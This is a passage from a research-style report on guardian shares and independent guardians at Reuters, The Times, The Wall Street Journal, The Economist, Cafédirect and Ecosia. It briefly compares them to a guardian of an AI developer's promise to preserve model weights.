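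The trustees received a Founders Share in each of the two companies, and the Principles now covered the whole group, including Thomson's legal and tax publishing. Woodbridge also accepted several duties under the draft agreement:

- **Voting.** It had to vote its shares consistently with the Principles and use its best efforts as a shareholder to see that the companies complied with them.
- **Notice.** It had to tell the trustees how it meant to vote at least ten days before any shareholders' meeting.
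- **Arbitration.** If the trustees objected and the two sides could not agree, three arbitrators would decide. Until then Woodbridge had to abstain on the disputed matter and try to have the vote postponed.
- **Sales.** It needed the trustees' consent to sell shares to any outsider who would end up with 15% or more.
- **Purchases.** Without their consent, it could not buy so many shares that either company lost a stock exchange listing.

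The companies also promised to consult the trustees' chairman before appointing or removing the editor-in-chief.

The trustees clearly got more than Ridley did for Jaguar. In one respect they also did better than Lawson over Britoil, because the Reuters arbitrators could order Woodbridge to perform the specific duty it had neglected. At Britoil, the main remedy for a broken promise was to replace the entire board.

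The group's constitution let it pay the expenses of the trustees' company and indemnify the trustees, so a lawsuit need not have ruined them. In a separate deed, both Thomson Reuters companies and the trustees' company promised the four press associations to use their best endeavours to ensure the group followed the Principles. The deed gave the associations a contractual right to complain, whereas most of the arrangements described so far give no such right to anyone other than the guardian.

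But Woodbridge's duties mostly concerned shareholders' votes, and shareholders seldom vote on journalism. Managers can close a bureau or cut the newsroom's budget without a shareholder vote. The editor-in-chief clause was more closely related to the agency's daily work, but it only required the companies to consult the chairman, who could not block an appointment.

### Who could outvote whom

The merger also changed the step-in votes. The May 2007 announcement briefly described the new formula, but the articles filed in February 2008 differ from that description in important ways.

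According to the announcement, the old power would apply if Woodbridge held 35% or less of the combined votes. If it held more, the trustees would get enough votes to exceed those of the outsider seeking control, or enough to form a majority with Woodbridge, whichever was greater. That wording would have given them some votes however large Woodbridge's stake was.

The filed articles also limited when the trustees could use their step-in votes. If Woodbridge had enough votes to pass a resolution by itself, and cast them in line with its agreement, the trustees had "no right to cast any vote" on it. An ordinary resolution, such as one to elect directors, needs more than half of the votes, and Woodbridge had 53% from the first day. As long as Woodbridge kept to its agreement, the trustees therefore could not use the step-in votes on most of the resolutions that decide who runs a company.

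The table treats the shareholders of both companies as one group with 100 votes and shows how many votes the trustees could cast on an ordinary resolution.

| Who holds the votes | Trustees' votes | Who can win |
|---|---|---|
| Old Reuters: bidder 30, others 70 | As many as they need | The trustees, against everyone |
| Woodbridge 53, others 47 | 0 | Woodbridge alone |
| Woodbridge 53, bidder 30, others 17 | 0 | Woodbridge alone |
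| Woodbridge 40, bidder 30, others 30 | 31 | Woodbridge and the trustees together, or Woodbridge and the bidder together |
| Woodbridge 34, bidder 30, others 36 | As many as they need | The trustees, against everyone |
| Woodbridge 34, others 66, no bidder | 0 | Whoever wins most of the 100 votes |

In the fourth row, the trustees get 31 votes, one more than the bidder's 30. (They would need only 21 to form a majority with Woodbridge, so the larger figure applies.) If Woodbridge and the trustees agree, they have 71 votes against 60. But if Woodbridge sides with the bidder, they have 70 votes against 61 for the trustees and everyone else. At the old Reuters, the trustees would have outvoted any alliance. Under the new formula, they could help Woodbridge defeat an outsider but could not outvote Woodbridge and the outsider together. They had to rely on Woodbridge's promises about how it would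 vote and to whom it would sell.

Special resolutions work differently because in a UK company they need 75% of the vote. If Woodbridge has 53 of 100 votes and a bidder has 30, the trustees get 88, enough to give them and Woodbridge together 141, exactly 75% of the new total of 188. The trustees could then block a special resolution even if everyone else supported it. But they get these votes only if an outsider has 30% or is trying to reach it, because the articles exclude Woodbridge from the trigger.

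The last row of the table shows why this exclusion matters. The trustees' chairman told The Baron that if Woodbridge fell below 35%, "then we have the possibility to step in". But the filed articles also required an outsider to have or want 30%. If no outsider did, a family-controlled Woodbridge with 34% could dominate a company whose other shareholders were scattered, and the trustees would have no votes.

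The drafting also left a gap. If Woodbridge held a majority and used it against the Principles, the clause that left the trustees without votes would not apply, but no other clause gave them any, so they would have had to go to arbitration.

The family probably would never have paid for a majority that it might lose whenever an outsider bought 30% of the shares, so the trustees had to give something up. But that doesn't explain why the formula had to take away their votes in cases where Woodbridge and the outsider were on the same side.

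### The 15% rule and the veto

The announcement said that the London company would keep the old 15% rule, under which an outsider who held more than 15% had to sell the excess and could not vote until they had sold it. The filed articles instead gave the trustees a hundred times as many votes as the other shareholders cast, and required the trustees to cast them in the same proportions.

Suppose an outsider has 20 votes, Woodbridge 53 and other shareholders 27, and everyone votes. The trustees add 5,300 votes to Woodbridge's side and 2,700 to the other shareholders' side. The outsider's share falls from 20% to about 0.25% (20 of 8,100 votes), so the defence works, but the share on Woodbridge's side rises from 53% to 66%. The trustees could choose whether to use this power but not which side it favoured, so using it against an outsider also strengthened Woodbridge.

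The veto was the power that still bound Woodbridge. Reuters Group's filing shows that the trustees could cast enough votes to defeat any resolution to change the articles protecting their share, wind up or reconstruct the company, or create shares with different voting rights. As with other UK special shares, the articles treated each of these changes as a variation of the Founders Share's rights. The articles also barred the company from buying back or cancelling the share.

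The Reuters trustees had no special right over the sale of part of the business, even the news service, although the Principles were mostly about news. BAA's golden share, by contrast, had expressly covered disposals of its airports.

### The trustees' reasons and the unions' charge

Pehr Gyllenhammar, the Swedish industrialist who chaired the trustees, said they were satisfied that the commitments from Woodbridge and the new group "will ensure the endurance and protection of the Reuters Trust Principles" (Newswatch, *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism*, 2007). Associated Press reported that he called the merger a watershed.

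The commercial case was that the merged company could compete with Bloomberg in financial data, and the fifth Principle required Reuters to expand and keep its leading position. The trustees could therefore say that the Principles conflicted and that they had to balance them. This is a weakness of giving a guardian several broad aims, because the guardian can nearly always find one that supports consent. A guardian whose only task was to prevent the deletion of an AI developer's stored model weights would find it harder to explain a waiver this way.

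Gyllenhammar was not a complete outsider either, having been a non-executive director of Reuters from 1984 until 1997, according to The Baron's *Obituary* (2024). He then chaired the trustees until 2012. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but someone with thirteen years on a company's board may find its commercial plans easier to accept than a stranger would.

The unions thought the trustees had broken the rule they existed to protect. In their letter, the unions asked, "why should anyone in the future pay attention to the remaining trust principles?" After the announcement, Barry Fitzpatrick of Britain's National Union of Journalists called the safeguards "worthless" in Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007). The unions also worried about jobs, since the companies planned to save more than $500 million a year within three years. In a later message to members,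 the Canadian Media Guild's *Joint union statement to members at Reuters*, the unions complained that the trustees had still not answered the questions in the letter.

Tom Glocer, Reuters' chief executive, replied to some of these fears at a press conference. He said Reuters would go on covering general news because financial customers needed it, and gave the example of the war in Iraq, which mattered to oil traders. This commercial reason to keep funding journalism was perhaps more reliable than the Principles, but it would last only as long as traders were willing to pay.

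The unions were right about the first Principle. A family with 53% of a company is "one interest", and no commitment about how it will vote changes that. The word "worthless" went too far, because the trustees kept their veto and gained duties they could enforce. But the exemption was irrevocable, so they had only one chance to ask for something in return. They could take Woodbridge to arbitration, but unlike the British government at Britoil, they could not recover the power they had waived.

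### The share after the merger

The London company lasted little more than a year. In 2009 Thomson Reuters decided to have a single parent company, in Toronto, and said that one set of shares would be simpler and attract larger investors. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) reported that the trustees supported the change. The company would redeem the London Founders Share and leave the Toronto one in place.

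The surviving share is therefore in an Ontario company, and the British rules on class rights no longer protect it. The trustees' own company is English, but the charter that contains their powers is Canadian, so their chairman was only partly right when he told The Baron that the legal basis of their power was "English company law". He also described the trustees' position as "basically the same situation today as it used to be in the past", which was roughly right for an outsider who wanted a 15% stake but wrong for the majority owner.

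In public the trustees presented themselves as a last resort. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who became chairman in 2013, said they would intervene if the family tried to sell the editorial department, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013). A year later he said that they tried to make the Principles known throughout the company and were not a committee that received and judged complaints (The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014)). A guardian that works this way may have considerable influence in private, but journalists who think managers have broken a Principle cannot expect a ruling from it.

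The largest test came in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial and risk division to investors led by Blackstone. The division, which supplied traders with data terminals, became a separate company called Refinitiv. The Baron's *Safeguarding Reuters* noted that the Principles evidently posed a barrier to this sale, although they had not stopped the merger ten years earlier. The barrier probably arose because the first Principle had covered the whole group since 2008, so it arguably applied to the terminals as well as the news.

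The sale went ahead. Reuters News stayed with Thomson Reuters and got a 30-year contract to supply Refinitiv with news for at least $325 million a year. The contract guaranteed the newsroom an income, which the Founders Share could not do. It isn't clear how much of this arrangement the trustees secured.

The contract did not give the trustees control over what Refinitiv did with the news. In 2019 Refinitiv kept Reuters articles about sensitive political subjects from its customers in China. The Baron's *Trustees finally find a voice* (2019) reported that the trustees were "incensed", and called this ironic because they seemed to have accepted the separation quietly. While Thomson Reuters owned the terminals, its directors had to have due regard to the Principles when running them. The Founders Share carried no votes in Refinitiv once it was a separate company. The same comment blamed Thomson's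 ownership for years of staff cuts and thinner coverage of breaking news, but did not accuse the family of telling journalists what to write.

The wording of the Principles has also changed. Under the first Principle in the 2008 articles, the whole group must never pass into the hands of one interest. In the current version, which Thomson Reuters publishes, that rule names only "Reuters", while the second Principle still covers Thomson Reuters as a whole. Selling a legal publishing business to a single buyer would not breach the new first Principle, but the family's control of Reuters is still hard to reconcile with it.

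The trustees were still active in January 2026, when Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2026) announced that Stephen Toope would succeed Kim Williams as chairman. They apparently still had not used the step-in votes, and by then they could hardly have done so. According to Woodbridge's *Schedule 13D*, Woodbridge and the family hold 70.56% of the common shares, based on the number outstanding on 31 March 2026. That leaves 29.44% for everyone else, so no outsider can reach 30% unless the family sells or the company issues new shares.

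Ontario law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for a special resolution, compared with 75% in Britain. Woodbridge and the family can now pass special resolutions alone, which they could not have done with 53%. If the Toronto company's charter still follows the 2008 formula, the trustees would have no step-in votes on special resolutions either. Only the trustees' veto prevents the family from using its votes to delete the Principles from the charter.

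## Guardians of editorial promises at The Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Economist

The Reuters trustees had strong powers over who owned the company but could not choose its editor. At three other news publishers, guardians also had a say in who the editor was, because an owner can change the coverage by replacing the editor. Each publisher gave its guardians this power in a different legal form.

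| | The Times and The Sunday Times | The Wall Street Journal | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians | Independent national directors | A special committee of five | Trustees |
| Source of their power | The publisher's articles, which it could not change without a minister's written consent | An agreement made when News Corp bought the paper's parent company | Shares with no economic value |
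| Consent needed for | Appointing or dismissing either editor, or selling either title | Appointing or removing three senior editors, or changing their authority | Appointing the editor or the chairman, and share transfers |

Only The Economist's trustees hold a guardian share in the strict sense. The Times and The Wall Street Journal are still relevant because their guardians' troubles had little to do with the legal form of the guardians' powers.

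### Murdoch's undertakings at The Times

In January 1981 the Thomson Organisation chose Rupert Murdoch, who already owned The Sun and the News of the World, to buy The Times and The Sunday Times. On 21 January he gave undertakings to a committee of the papers' chairman, both editors and three national directors, who already sat on the holding company's board. Times Newspapers Holdings' *The Future of Times Newspapers* (1981), released the next day, lists the undertakings. Nobody could appoint or remove an editor, or sell either paper, unless a majority of the national directors agreed. The national directors would also arbitrate disputes and approve any new national directors. The editors would choose their staff, and neither Murdoch nor his managers would instruct them on which news and opinion to publish.

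John Biffen, the trade secretary, approved the sale on 27 January without asking the Monopolies and Mergers Commission to investigate. The government cited the papers' financial difficulties, according to the culture department's later *Consultation on minded to decision by the Secretary of State*. Harold Evans, then editor of The Sunday Times and part of a rival management bid, believed his paper was highly profitable and did not qualify for this exemption. He later regretted staying on the committee to make the guarantees watertight instead of campaigning for an investigation. By his account, Biffen quoted his praise of the guarantees in Parliament but left out that he preferred his own group's bid.

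The first test came within about a year, after Evans had moved to The Times. The board of the publishing company decided to transfer ownership of the two titles to its parent, News International. The national directors would then have been guarding a company that no longer owned the newspapers. Evans said only two of the nine directors attended the meeting. NZPA's *'Times’ transfer illegal, says former editor* reported that William Rees-Mogg, Evans's predecessor at The Times, wrote to Biffen that the transfer broke the agreements on which the sale had depended. Biffen told Parliament that without the national directors' consent the transfer's validity "may well be open to doubt" (Hansard (1982)).

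The national directors objected and Murdoch reversed the transfer. They could rely on a clear rule about disposals, and they found out while the transfer could still be undone.

### Evans resigns

Evans described his departure under oath thirty years later, in the Leveson Inquiry into the British press's *Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012). He said Murdoch was an encouraging owner for six months. From the autumn of 1981, by his account, they quarrelled, mainly because The Times would not always support the government's economic policy. He said Murdoch called in his staff without telling him and complained to them about the paper.

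The undertakings let the editor run the paper within an annual budget fixed by the board. Evans said the board never gave him one, so he had no agreed sum to spend as he chose. Management told him in writing that he could not send a reporter to a fire without authorisation. These limits on spending greatly weakened his promised independence without anyone having to dismiss him or order him to change an article.

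Evans turned to the national directors. One of the six seats was empty, and four directors backed him. The fifth, Edward Pickering, a Murdoch appointee, answered by recalling his work for Lord Beaverbrook, a notoriously dictatorial press owner. Evans took this to mean that he should expect no help.

Murdoch had asked the directors to approve Evans's resignation. They refused and told him he would have to ask Evans. Evans heard about this only later, from one of the directors. They had done what the articles required, and Evans could have stayed. He resigned anyway in March 1982 because he did not want to keep producing a newspaper in those conditions.

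Murdoch disputes much of this. He told the same inquiry that he had never tried to influence the paper's editorial line, and that he sacked Evans after hearing of an "insurrection" among the staff (Ponsford, 2012, *Sir Harold Evans*). But sacking Evans required the approval of the national directors, who, according to Evans, had refused it.

In Parliament, the Labour MP John Fraser called Evans's resignation constructive dismissal, which means making a job so unpleasant that the employee leaves. Biffen replied that Evans had been "under no obligation to resign" and had chosen not to take his case to the directors (Hansard (1982)). Evans had taken his complaints to them, though apparently without asking for a formal ruling. A ruling might have forced the board to set a budget, but it would not have improved his working relationship with Murdoch.

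The government had kept the right to approve changes to the articles but left the national directors to judge complaints about editorial independence. In 1983 Norman Tebbit, by then the responsible minister, declined to meet either the directors or Evans (Hansard (1983)). In 1982 Jonathan Aitken, a Conservative, had called the guarantees "make-believe" and said that in practice nobody could enforce them (Hansard (1982)). The reversal of the titles transfer showed that this was too sweeping, but it was a fair criticism of the promise that the editor would be left alone.

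### The Wall Street Journal's committee hears too late

Murdoch's News Corp bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in December 2007. The Bancroft family had controlled Dow Jones for a century and made an independent committee a condition of the sale, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007) describes the committee's powers. The committee had to approve hiring or removing the Journal's managing editor, its editorial page editor and the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires. These editors had sole power to hire and fire their subordinates and to make news decisions, within budgets set by News Corp. They could appeal to the committee if someone interfered, and the committee could go to court to enforce its decisions. It could also veto changes to the editors' authority or reporting lines. That veto would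 have been useful to Evans, who kept his title but lost much of his control.

The Journal committee's members included a former head of the Associated Press and a former president of Tribune Publishing. Each received $100,000 a year, according to Jack Shafer of Slate, quoted in Talking Biz News' *Shafer* (2008). Shafer thought the committee was paid a lot for very little work. The fee could have paid for close monitoring, but a guardian with an easy, well-paid position also has a reason not to quarrel with the owner. At The Times, the publisher paid for the national directors, who cost little compared with running the papers.

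Marcus Brauchli was the Journal's managing editor when News Corp took over. In early April 2008 the new publisher, Robert Thomson, and the new chief executive of Dow Jones, Les Hinton, told him they would prefer to choose their own managing editor, according to a report summarised by Talking Biz News (2008). Brauchli agreed to resign. The committee's members first heard of it on 21 April, when Murdoch telephoned them separately. They had a few hours at most to confer before the news was public. NBC News' *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned* reported that Time magazine published the story that evening and that Dow Jones announced the resignation the next day.

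Brauchli said it was "not our view" that he had to report a voluntary resignation to the committee. The committee disagreed, finding that the resignation "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". In its report, quoted by Poynter (2011), it said there was "no practical way to 'unresign' Brauchli and start the process over".

The committee could still have refused to approve Thomson, News Corp's choice of successor. It called the process that had involved Thomson and Hinton unacceptable, but accepted an apology from Hinton and approved Thomson as an "excellent choice", according to the marketing publication WARC.

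The committee said in its defence that no issue of editorial integrity had played a part in Brauchli's departure. Brauchli had assured its members of this, as Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Committee That Failed* reported. But he was leaving with a settlement, according to Shafer, so he had little reason to start a dispute. Dean Starkman, a former Journal reporter, argued in Talking Biz News' *WSJ editorial oversight committee failed in first test* (2008) that it hardly mattered whether Brauchli objected, because the committee's duty was to the newspaper and its readers. He also thought that Thomson's arrival had already changed Brauchli's authority, and that this change needed the committee's approval. If he was right, the committee had missed a chance to act months before the resignation.

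When a phone-hacking scandal at Murdoch's British papers led Hinton to resign in 2011, the committee said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at the Journal or Dow Jones, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Dow Jones Special Committee (2016) later announced that Paul Ingrassia, a former Journal editor, had filled a vacancy left by a member's death.

### Can a resignation defeat a guardian?

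Shafer wrote that Murdoch had used the same "end run" against both editors. In each case the guardians could veto a dismissal, but the editor left without being formally dismissed. The guardians in London had known about the conflict for months and supported Evans, who left because he had had enough. The committee in New York did not know there was anything to oppose. A duty to notify the guardians early would have helped in New York but changed little in London.

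The guardians also keep their say over the next editor when an editor resigns. In 2013, after James Harding resigned from The Times, its national directors at first refused to approve News UK's nominees, John Witherow for The Times and Martin Ivens for The Sunday Times, because they suspected a plan to weaken the separation of the two papers. They approved both men after interviewing them and obtaining written assurances. Ofcom, the media regulator, describes the episode in *Application by News Corp UK and Ireland Limited to release the Undertakings* (2021).

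The nominees edited the papers as acting editors during the nine months it took. A veto over appointments is much weaker if the company can leave its candidate in the job. Still, News UK had to give assurances it might otherwise have withheld, whereas the Journal's committee approved Thomson after receiving little more than an apology.

The claim that guardians fail when the protected person resigns is therefore only partly right. A resignation defeats a veto that covers only dismissal. A guardian who must also approve the successor can make forcing someone out much less rewarding, but only if the guardian is willing to refuse the owner's preferred candidate. An agreement could also delay any resignation for, say, 30 days and require the guardian to interview the editor privately during that time. This would expose a secret settlement, but it could not keep an exhausted editor from leaving.

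Promises to AI have a similar gap if a model can ask the developer not to keep its weights, as in Forethought's draft policy. The developer trains the model and words the question, so it could get such a request far more easily than Murdoch could get a resignation. The guardian would need to hear about the request and be able to question the model independently before anyone deleted the weights. Deletion can't be undone, whereas News Corp could have offered Brauchli his job back.

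### The Economist's trustees and the 2015 sale

The trustees' power over share transfers at The Economist was tested in 2015, when Pearson wanted to sell its 50% stake. Any change of ownership needed the consent of the trustees and of the A shareholders, who included the Cadbury, Rothschild, Schroder and Agnelli families, according to Fortune's *Pearson in talks to sell stake in The Economist* (2015). The trustees' job was to preserve the independence of the company's ownership and of the paper's editing.

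The main buyer was Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company. EXOR's *Acquisition of ordinary shares and B special shares in The Economist Group* (2015) gives the price it paid as £287 million. The Economist Group bought back the rest of Pearson's stake for about £182 million and decided to sell its London offices. The purchase and the buyback together raised Exor's stake from 4.7% to 43.4%.

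Exor announced in August that the sale required the trustees' approval and the support of 75% of the shareholders. The accompanying changes limited the voting rights of any single shareholder and prevented anyone from owning more than half of the company. Exor became the largest shareholder but, unlike the Thomson family at Reuters, could not take majority control.

The chairman said in Press Gazette's *Pearson sells 50 per cent Economist stake for £469m* that the trustees, the board and the editor fully supported the transaction, and that the reorganised shares would reinforce the paper's independence. It is unclear how much of the reorganisation the trustees had asked for, but they were in a position to ask because Exor needed their approval before it could complete its purchase. News Corp, by contrast, could settle with Brauchli before telephoning the committee.

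The sale was also a fairly easy test of the trustees. Exor had been a shareholder for six years, the board welcomed it, and nobody was trying to force the sale through over the trustees' objections. The sale didn't test how they would deal with an owner who wanted to get rid of the editor. If the editor resigned under pressure, the trustees would have a say over the successor, as the guardians of The Times and the Journal did, but the value of that power would again depend on their willingness to refuse a candidate.

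### Interference that nobody saw

These cases may make guardians look weaker than they are, because a guardian that works well may discourage an owner from interfering, leaving no dispute to report. News UK told Ofcom that the Times' national directors had not had to settle any dispute between the owner and the editors in the previous ten years.

That record is consistent with a successful deterrent, but it has other possible explanations. News UK chose the candidates for editor, so it could pick people who already agreed with Murdoch. It also managed the editors once appointed, so one who disagreed might keep quiet to protect his career. Both editors told the government that they knew of no attempt to restrict them, but they were employees writing in support of their employer's application to end the undertakings.

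Murdoch's own statements are better evidence, because he described himself as constrained at the papers with guardians but spoke openly about his influence at The Sun, which had no guardians or similar undertakings. In 2007 he told a House of Lords committee that "the law" prevented him from instructing the editors of The Times and The Sunday Times, and that the independent board was there to stop him interfering. At the press inquiry in 2012 he said that any politician who wanted his views on major matters "only had to read the editorials in The Sun".

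This comparison is far from controlled, because The Sun is a tabloid with different readers and a reputation for independence was worth more commercially to The Times. Murdoch also had a reason to exaggerate how closely the rules bound him. Ofcom concluded that the directors had acted as "some constraint", but said it could not judge what would have happened without them. That seems right, since the directors had reversed the transfer of the titles and held up two appointments, which gave an owner reason to take their formal powers seriously. There is much less reason to think they prevented the kind of quiet pressure Evans described.

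### How the Times undertakings ended

News UK first asked to loosen the rules in January 2019, so the two papers could share journalists. The government agreed that July and replaced the 1981 conditions with new undertakings, but only after requiring changes to the guardians' role. It thought the old arrangements "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities", according to DCMS's *Notice of Acceptance* (2019).

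The draft in News UK's *Undertakings instead of conditions attached to the Secretary of State’s consent* limited each national director's service to nine years and required the directors to report to the minister on compliance. The final version also required them to meet the editors at least twice a year. Thirty-eight years after Murdoch made his promises, the directors now had a regular occasion to ask about interference without waiting for an editor to complain.

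The new system lasted less than three years. In February 2021 News UK asked the government to drop the undertakings altogether. It argued that falling print sales, the move online and the pandemic had left its papers at a disadvantage against competitors that could merge their daily and Sunday operations.

The Competition and Markets Authority largely agreed, but its findings supported only half of the request. It found that the duty to keep the papers separate prevented substantial savings, but that complying with the independence rules, including the requirement for national directors, accounted for only a small part of the papers' costs. The government could therefore have let the papers merge their operations while keeping the guardians.

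Ofcom pointed out that the minister could vary the undertakings to keep some safeguards. It expected commercial pressure to protect accuracy, since readers would stop reading a paper they could not trust, but was less sure that the same pressure would protect an editor's freedom. It still concluded that ending the undertakings was unlikely to harm the public interest, mainly because readers had many other sources of news. Because Ofcom was asked whether the public could find other opinions elsewhere, it had no reason to insist that Murdoch's company keep its promise to the editors.

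The national directors, whose job was to guard the undertakings, wrote to the government that these promises were no longer relevant. Five people and organisations objected in the summer of 2021, but nobody responded to the final consultation that winter, according to the UK government's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022). The minister, Nadine Dorries, released News UK from the undertakings on 10 February 2022, and the national directors resigned soon afterwards, as Press Gazette's *Directors purge Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch legal undertakings end* reported.

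In their place News UK proposed new clauses in the editors' contracts and a committee of at least three people to settle disputes over editorial independence. The committee would normally have no say over hiring or dismissing an editor. It could consider a dismissal only if the editor complained that the dismissal was connected with a restriction on their independence, so it would have no role if an editor accepted a settlement and left quietly. Only the editor could sue over a breach of the contract, and the public might never hear of the breach. The Reuters trustees had at least obtained enforceable duties from the Thomson family in return for their waiver. Under News UK's proposal, Ofcom noted, nothing would stop the company from rewriting the editors' contracts or dissolving the committee.

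## Veto shares that protect a company's purpose: Cafédirect and Ecosia

The guardians of Reuters and The Times mainly watched for a new owner or a new editor. A company can also abandon its purpose without changing owners. The coffee company Cafédirect and the search engine Ecosia tried to prevent this with a veto share.

### Cafédirect's guardians

Oxfam and three fair-trade organisations founded Cafédirect in 1991 to buy from small farmers at above-market prices. In 2004 it offered shares to the public. According to 3BL Media's *Cafedirect aims high with biggest ethical share issue*, the founders would keep 39%, farmers' groups would get 5% and the right to elect two directors, and investors would hold the rest.

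One share, with a face value of 25p, differs from all the others. The Guardian Share Company holds it, and that company has three members: Oxfam's trading company, a company owned by the coffee growers, and Oikocredit, a Dutch cooperative that finances farmers and small businesses in poorer countries. Cafédirect's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) lists the share's rights:

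- **A director.** The guardians appoint one member of Cafédirect's board.
- **A veto.** Cafédirect needs their consent to change its objects (the purposes stated in its articles) or the key principles of its "Gold Standard", a document setting out its commitments to growers and the environment.
- **Consultation.** Cafédirect must consult them before changing any other wording in the Gold Standard. If they do not all agree, the change goes to the shareholders as a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes.

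The guardians' rights in the accounts are much narrower than Cafédirect's web page *Farmer voice* claims. The page says the guardians can "overpower any decision" that could derail the company's good work, but their rights don't cover prices, suppliers, borrowing or the sale of a brand, for example.

The three members also own ordinary shares in Cafédirect. Oikocredit has 28%, Oxfam 9% and the growers' company 4%. Oikocredit could block a special resolution by itself, so for now the veto adds little to the guardians' ordinary votes. The veto would matter more if they sold their shares or the company issued many new ones. Issuing about 1.3 million shares, on top of the existing 11.4 million, would take Oikocredit below the 25% it needs to be sure of blocking a resolution alone, but the veto would remain.

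These guardians are closer to the company than the Reuters trustees were. Monica Middleton, who chairs the Guardian Share Company, sits on Cafédirect's board as the guardian company's nominee and used to run Oikocredit's British operation. Cafédirect's *Notice of Annual General Meeting* (2025) shows that another director, the manager of a Peruvian coffee cooperative, also sits on the Guardian Share Company's board. Four of Cafédirect's seven directors are nominees of the guardian company or its members.

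Unlike The Wall Street Journal's committee, Cafédirect's guardians can expect to hear about a plan while the board is still discussing it. The growers also have a reason to pay attention, since most of Cafédirect's coffee comes from their cooperatives. But a director who has supported a plan in the boardroom may find it awkward to oppose it as a guardian.

### Occasions for asking consent

There seems to be no public record of the guardians refusing consent, or of Cafédirect formally asking for it, though the company has had some occasions to ask. Cafédirect's *Report and Consolidated Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* (2023) describes a new Gold Standard launched in 2021 and "refined" a year later to focus on 12 initiatives. Its *Annual Report for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2025) describes another relaunch in 2024, this time as a "manifesto". If any of this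 changed the wording, the guardians had a right to be consulted, which may have happened informally through their nominee on the board.

Cafédirect's *Annual Review 2014* (2015) reports that the Gold Standard committed the company to investing at least 50% of its profits in a programme led by growers, and that the company had just introduced a "50% of profits to growers" mark. The company's accounts for 2022 and later years instead give the figure as one third and attribute it to the articles. The two promises may have applied at the same time or counted different things. But if the 50% was a key principle and the company dropped it, the guardians should have been able to veto the change.

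None of the three rights covered the largest recent change in Cafédirect's business. In June 2023 it bought the loss-making British business of the Irish coffee company Bewley's with a loan from Triodos, a bank that is itself a social enterprise. Results fell short of expectations, and the bank commissioned an independent review but took no substantive action afterwards.

Debt could threaten the growers more than an amendment to the articles would. The bank's loans are secured on all of the group's assets. In June 2026 the directors reported a material uncertainty about whether Cafédirect could stay in business, though they expected it to. If Cafédirect defaulted, the bank could seek a sale of the brands to repay the loans, and the buyer would have no duty to follow the Gold Standard.

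That month the board also proposed several changes to the articles. One, set out in Cafédirect's *Notice of Annual General Meeting* (2026), would remove a £3.75 million limit on share capital but keep the guardians' single share. The notice doesn't mention the guardians' consent, which the company probably didn't need because the proposals didn't change its objects or the Gold Standard.

### How Ecosia's owners gave up the right to sell

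Ecosia spends its profits on planting trees. Christian Kroll founded it in 2009, and the entrepreneur Tim Schumacher later became a co-owner. In CleanTechnica's *Investor Tim Schumacher Explains Ecosia's Shift To A Self-Owned Company* (2018), Schumacher estimated that Ecosia would have been worth tens of millions of euros by the usual standards of the internet economy.

Kroll had promised never to sell the company or take profits out of it. He and Schumacher could together have rewritten an ordinary promise in the company's constitution, so they considered other legal forms. According to stewards.gr, they worried that a non-profit could in theory be converted back into an ordinary business and sold. A foundation would have been more secure, but it was expensive to set up and run, and might have limited their freedom to manage the business.

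In 2018 Ecosia adopted steward-ownership, a structure in which the people running a company control it but cannot cash in its value. A foundation took a small stake in Ecosia with a veto over any attempt to undo the structure. In *Trees not profits*, Kroll describes the two restrictions as "legally binding and irreversible": nobody can sell shares at a profit or hold them from outside the company, and nobody can take profits out.

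Steward-ownership separates the two rights that an ordinary share combines:

| | Votes on ordinary business | Claim on profits | Veto over the protected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People running the company | Yes | No | No |
| Outside investors, if there are any | No | Yes | No |
| Foundation | Few or none | No | Yes |

Nobody inside or outside Ecosia holds economic rights in the company, according to Purpose Foundation's *Ecosia*. Schumacher, who had invested before it was clear that the company would work, gave up his right to get any of that money back.

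Suppose a larger search company offered €50 million for Ecosia. The owners could not accept without first changing the rules that bar them from selling at a profit or to an outsider. That change would need the foundation's consent, and the foundation would receive none of the money either. Jaguar's shareholders, by contrast, stood to double their money when they voted to let Ford in. Because Ecosia's owners cannot profit from a sale, they have less reason to press the foundation for a waiver, which makes its job as guardian easier.

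Outside investors who hold shares without votes in a steward-owned company cannot remove managers who waste their money. The foundation can't either if its only power is to refuse a sale. Investors who see this risk may offer less money or decide not to invest.

Greaterthan is owned by the people who work in it. Its *Articles of Association* create a single guardian share that normally has no vote, but the directors must get the holder's written consent before they liquidate the company, arrange its sale, or sell "all or a material part" of its assets. Cafédirect's three rights don't cover asset sales. People could still disagree about what counts as a material part of Greaterthan's assets.

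The tax lawyer Ineke Koele calls the veto share the "light model". In *Stewardship Ownership Foundation*, she contrasts it with the structure of companies such as Bosch and Patagonia, which give the votes to one body and the money to a charitable one. She classes Ecosia's share as a mission lock, which protects a company's purpose, rather than an asset lock, which keeps its wealth out of private hands. Ecosia's share seems to be both, because the company also bans taking profits out.

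### Who binds the foundation

Ecosia's restrictions can be reversed if the foundation consents. The Reuters trustees also had a veto, but they waived their most important rule for the Thomson family. A purpose is safer if the guardian's own rules limit when it may consent.

The Purpose Foundation holds veto shares in companies around the world, while a separate body, Purpose Stiftung gGmbH, is responsible for companies based in Germany, such as Ecosia. A three-person board manages the foundation. An Entrepreneurs' Council, elected by the companies in which the foundation holds veto shares, serves as a check on the board. The foundation's articles contain the principles of steward-ownership, and the board cannot change or further specify these principles without the council's consent.

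The council stops three people from quietly redefining the principles every company signed up to. It is less useful when the companies themselves want weaker principles, because they elect the council. Its power over the principles also isn't the same as a power to review each consent to a sale. The German body responsible for companies like Ecosia may not have the same check.

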